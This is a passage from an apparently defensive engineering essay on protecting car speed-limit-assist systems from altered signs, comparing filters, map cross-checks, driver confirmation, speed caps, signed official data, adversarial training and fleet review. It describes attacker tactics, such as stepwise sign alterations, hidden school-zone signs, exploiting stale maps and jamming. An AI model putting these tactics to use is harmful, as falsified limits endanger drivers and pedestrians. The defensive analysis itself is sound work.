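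Test drives on public roads can replace the invented figures with measured ones. According to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*, Euro NCAP is introducing drives of around 1,200 miles in at least three countries. Drives of that length can reveal a filter that often rejects true limits, but they can't prove that false alarms are rare. Even if a car raised no false alarms in 1,200 miles, the true rate could still be as high as about one every 400 miles, at 95% confidence.

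### Small errors at several signs

The size-of-change rule predicts that the next limit will be close to the last one the car accepted. Its prediction therefore comes from the readings that the attacker is falsifying, and errors can add up as they do in the water tank. If the true limit is s at every sign and the rule allows a change of d, then after n altered signs the car may hold a limit of up to

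s + nd

Suppose a road's 35 mph limit is missing from the map, and the car's filter rejects a reading only if it isn't a legal speed limit or differs from the last accepted limit by more than 10 mph. If someone alters five signs in a row so that the car reads 45, 55, 65, 75 and 85, the filter accepts every reading. It would have rejected 85 mph, the reading in McAfee's test, at the first sign.

The car also has trouble returning to the correct limit. After only two altered signs, it holds a limit of 55 and rejects every unaltered 35 sign that follows because the drop is 20 mph, so the attacker doesn't need to alter those signs. A rule that limits increases but accepts any decrease would bring the car back to 35 at the first unaltered sign, but it would also accept any false low limit.

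A map cross-check keeps accepted readings from climbing above m + t, however many signs are altered. If the map shows 35 on this road and the tolerance is 10, the upper bound is 45. Where the map has no speed limit, the road-type rule sets the upper bound, which is 55 in the earlier example.

The map cross-check still accepts a reading of 45 at every sign, but a running sum can catch the repetition. Suppose the filter adds up how far each reading exceeds the map's limit, subtracts 2 mph per sign, and raises an alarm when the sum passes 15. The first false 45 brings the sum to 8, and the second brings it to 16 and raises an alarm. Each honest sign lowers the sum by only 2, so an attacker who wants to avoid alarms can cause this error at no more than one sign in five in the long run. Counting only readings above the map's limit prevents false alarms in cases like Wales, where the true limits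 were lower than the map's.

Keeping a running sum of past errors helps less in a car than in a water plant. A tank overflows only after many small errors have accumulated, but a single speed-limit sign misread as 45 can put a pedestrian at risk immediately, and no running sum in one car will catch it. What the car does with that reading therefore matters more.

### Using the lower of the camera and the map

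The simplest response is for the car to compare the reading with the map and use the lower number:

limit used = min(v, m)

On the 35 mph street, this rule makes misreadings of 40, 45 and 85 harmless if the map is correct. The upper tolerance no longer affects the car's speed. The rule might also have helped in the Belgian test of Tesla's system, where the screen often showed a higher limit than the sign.

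Where a limit has been raised, a car that uses the lower of the map and sign limits keeps to the old one until the next map update. This rule would also conflict with the European Commission's view that a real sign takes precedence. A designer could reduce the conflict by displaying the sign's limit and using the lower one only for cruise control.

Map errors alone can make the rule dangerous. In *Perils of using speed zone data to assess real world compliance*, Chevalier, Clarke and colleagues (2017) found that an Australian database gave some motorways the 50 or 60 km/h limits typical of local roads. A car that always took the lower value would slow to those limits among traffic moving at motorway speed. They found the fault by comparing the database with a second map, and a carmaker could do the same before installing a map.

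An attacker who knows the rule gains nothing from a false high limit where the map is right, but could look for streets where the map's limit is too high. If the limit has dropped from 45 to 35 and the map still shows 45, a false reading of 45 passes the check, and the lower of the two values is still 45.

Hiding a sign still works if the lower limit is only on the sign and not in the map. On a street mapped at 35 mph, a hidden 20 mph school-zone sign leaves the car's limit at 35. A car can miss a lower limit at roadworks in the same way, even without an attacker. Bargeton and colleagues consider it unavoidable that cameras miss some signs behind other vehicles, especially trucks. A map could store school zones with their hours, but it would also need the dates of school holidays.

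Accepting any low number makes false low limits easier to exploit, because a sheet of paper that shows 5 mph can almost stop the car on a fast road. A tolerance on the low side removes the most extreme values, and the car can slow gently to give following drivers time to react. But if that tolerance is too tight, the car would again reject true roadworks limits.

### Asking the driver and capping the speed

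A car can also require the driver's confirmation before it raises its set speed. The plausibility checks still accept the same readings, but a driver who has seen the 35 sign can refuse a false 45. The usual problem is habit. If six of the 20 signs that a car passes each day raise the limit, the driver will get six requests a day, nearly all of them correct, and will soon accept them without looking.

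The car could ask the driver to confirm a reading only when the camera reads a higher limit than the map. With the invented figures above, a quarter of the disagreements are of this kind, so without an attack a request would appear about once every five days. It could show both numbers so the driver knows why the car is asking. This method wouldn't work in a car without a driver. Where there is a driver, an attacker's best option would be to choose a wide street where 45 seems reasonable, or a time when drivers are tired.

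Warnings need a similar limit. Many systems let drivers choose how far above the speed limit a warning sounds, and this offset adds to any misreading. If the car reads 35 as 45 and the offset is 5 mph, the driver hears nothing until 50. IIHS describes a car with offsets of up to 15 mph, which would delay the warning until 60. A designer could add the offset to the lower of the camera's and the map's speed limits. If the map correctly listed 35, a 5 mph offset would then still trigger the warning at 40.

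Drivers switch off a system that interrupts them too often. Awan reported Thatcham's view that repeated errors also lead drivers to do this, which removes the safety benefit entirely. IIHS cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of American drivers said they would accept warnings about speeding, but only about half would accept a system that slowed the car.

A speed cap works without the driver's attention. The car still accepts the reading but goes no faster than the traffic and the road seem to justify. If other cars on the street are doing 38 mph, a cap at that speed removes most of the harm of a false 45 mph reading. Unlike a check on readings, a cap also works when someone has hidden the sign.

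Other drivers are not a reliable guide to the limit. In an American survey that IIHS cites, 37% of drivers admitted going 10 mph over the limit on a residential street in the past month. According to Claims Journal, a study that Tesla released in September 2026 found that the company's cars match the speed of surrounding traffic, so they may speed when other drivers do. At night there may be no traffic to measure, so an attacker could wait for an empty road. The same sign may also have misled other cars in the traffic.

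When the street is empty, the car could use the road's appearance to cap its speed. *ISA²* (2018), an early attempt at this, describes neural networks trained on videos of appropriate driving to estimate a suitable speed directly from camera images. That speed may be lower than the legal limit. But a wide, straight street with a 35 limit can look much like one with a 45 limit, and the estimate depends on the same camera as the sign reader.

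A cap based only on the country's highest speed limit is much weaker, because a false reading of 45 is well below it. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) describes a United Nations rule of this kind for advanced driver assistance.

### Adding a source the attacker cannot reach

If the car could check its readings against the road authority's record of limit changes, it could accept a real new 45 sign and reject an altered 35 sign without any change in tolerance.

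Parts of such a system exist. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that revised European rules, in force since January 2025, require speed limit data to be available in standard formats at national access points. Companies that provide traffic information must use the authorities' data if it is good enough. TomTom's *Unified Speed Restrictions* reports that in some countries the authorities also supply the limits currently shown on electronic signs.

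A roadside transmitter could send the speed limit directly to passing cars. To stop an attacker from sending false limits, the authority would add a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any car can check. The signed message would have to include the place and time, or an attacker could record a genuine message on a 45 mph road and replay it on the 35 mph street.

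Such a source puts little burden on drivers but a heavy one on the authorities. Every road crew would have to enter a temporary limit when it puts up the sign and remove the entry when it leaves. If a crew forgot, the car would face a real sign that contradicts the official record. An attacker could also jam the radio signal, so the car needs a safe response to a missing message. If it went back to trusting the camera, the attacker could combine a cheap jammer with an altered sign.

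Attackers can also tamper with maps. Sato, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Threats and Impacts of HD Map Tampering Attacks*, list three routes for doing so: a compromised supplier, the update process, and maps that anyone can edit. A false map entry can reach every car that downloads the map, whereas an altered sign affects only the cars that pass it. The map layer that holds speed limits is typically updated every few days to weeks, so a false limit could remain for that long. Their simulation tested false lane widths, so it doesn't show how cars would respond to false speed limits.

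Sato and colleagues recommend cryptographic checks on map updates. These would stop someone from changing the data on its way to the car, but they can't help if the data was already false when the map company signed it. A second map may catch such an error if the two companies didn't copy the limit from the same source.

### Hardening the classifier

Hardening the classifier leaves the accepted set unchanged and makes its wrong readings harder to cause. The standard method is adversarial training. For each training image, a program looks for the permitted alteration that does most to confuse the classifier, and then trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. The aim is to minimise

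average over signs of (largest loss under any permitted alteration)

The engineer could focus this training on the errors that the filter accepts. For the 35 mph street, the classifier would be trained on signs altered to read 25, 30, 40 and 45, with extra weight on 45 because that misreading would do the most harm. Training on 85 is less useful because the map cross-check already rejects it. This approach seems sensible, but it needs testing, because a classifier that resists one set of alterations may still fail on others.

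Adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate on clean signs. A loss of one percentage point would cause an extra misreading every five days in a car that passes 20 signs a day. An attacker who knows about the training can use a larger alteration, or a kind that was not included. They can also print a complete 45 sign, which a good classifier should read as 45. The systems that add rules about shapes and symbols would also accept a false speed limit sign, because it satisfies those rules.

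### Comparing readings across a fleet

A running sum in one car can't catch a single altered sign, but a carmaker can catch it by adding up reports about that sign from many cars. Suppose the carmaker records every difference between a reading and the map, and asks for a review after 20 cars have read 45 where the map shows 35. The altered sign in the earlier estimate misled 1,000 cars a day for a month. If each of those cars reported its reading, the review could start within half an hour.

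The review has to establish whether the limit has changed or someone has altered the sign. Google describes a process that could help. When it suspects that a limit has changed, it looks for recent Street View images or asks partners for pictures of that stretch of road. Software and staff together identify the sign in the partners' pictures and read the limit. A person may well notice tape on a 35 sign, while software that resembles the car's classifier might misread the sign as the car did.

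TomTom also compares the speeds of successive vehicles with the permanent limit, because a change in speed may indicate a temporary limit. This check is useful at roadworks but less so against an attack, because cars that automatically adopt the false 45 speed up and so seem to confirm it. Speeds from cars under manual control would be more independent evidence.

Drivers would hardly notice the comparison of sign readings between cars, apart from the data their cars send. The main danger is that the carmaker treats agreement between cars as proof and changes the map. If the map gives a limit of 45 and the tolerance is 10, the map cross-check accepts readings up to 55. An attacker could alter a sign so that cars read it as 55, wait for the map to change to 55, and then alter the sign again to produce a reading of 65. The map's error would grow with each update, even though no single reading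 exceeded the tolerance.

To prevent this, a carmaker could require a signed official record or a human review before it raises any limit in the map. It could accept weaker evidence for lowering a limit, because a false low entry usually does less harm, but the motorways that Chevalier and colleagues describe show that lowering a limit also needs some check. Until the review is finished, cars that use the lower of the camera and the map would stay at 35.

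### The options on the 35 mph street

Several of these measures work better together. The car can use the lower limit at once, check with the driver or an official record before adopting the higher one, and report the difference to the carmaker. If the sign is a real new 45, the driver only has to answer one request. An attacker who alters a 35 sign has to deceive the driver as well as the camera, or else falsify the official record, which a sticker on the sign doesn't change.

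The table shows each measure separately. In every case, the true limit and the last accepted limit are both 35 mph, and traffic is moving at 38 mph. The three rules from the earlier example apply, with a map tolerance of 10 mph unless the table gives another. Each speed in the table is the highest an attacker can cause by making the camera misread the sign, if the car drives at the limit it uses.

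| Option | Top speed, map shows 35 | Top speed, map still shows 45 | Cost to drivers | Attacker's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of 10 mph | 45 | 50 | Car rejects true changes of 15 mph or more | Aim for the highest accepted value |
| Tolerance of 5 mph | 40 | 50 | Car rejects true changes of 10 mph or more, including the 35 sign if the map shows 45 | Look for outdated map entries |
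| Lower of camera and map | 35 | 45 | Car ignores raised limits until the map changes | Hide a school-zone sign or show a false low limit |
| Ask before any increase | 35, or 45 if the driver agrees | 35, or 50 if the driver agrees | Frequent requests | Rely on habit |
| Cap at traffic speed | 38 | 38 | Car may stay slow behind slow traffic | Wait for an empty road |
| Signed official record | 35 | 35 | Car may ignore a new sign that is not yet in the record | Jam the signal or falsify the record at its source |
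| Hardened classifier | 45, but less often | 50, but less often | Possibly more errors on clean signs | Print a false sign |
| Fleet comparison | 45 until the review, then 35 | 50 until the review, then 35 | Car sends data about its journeys | Get the false limit into the map |
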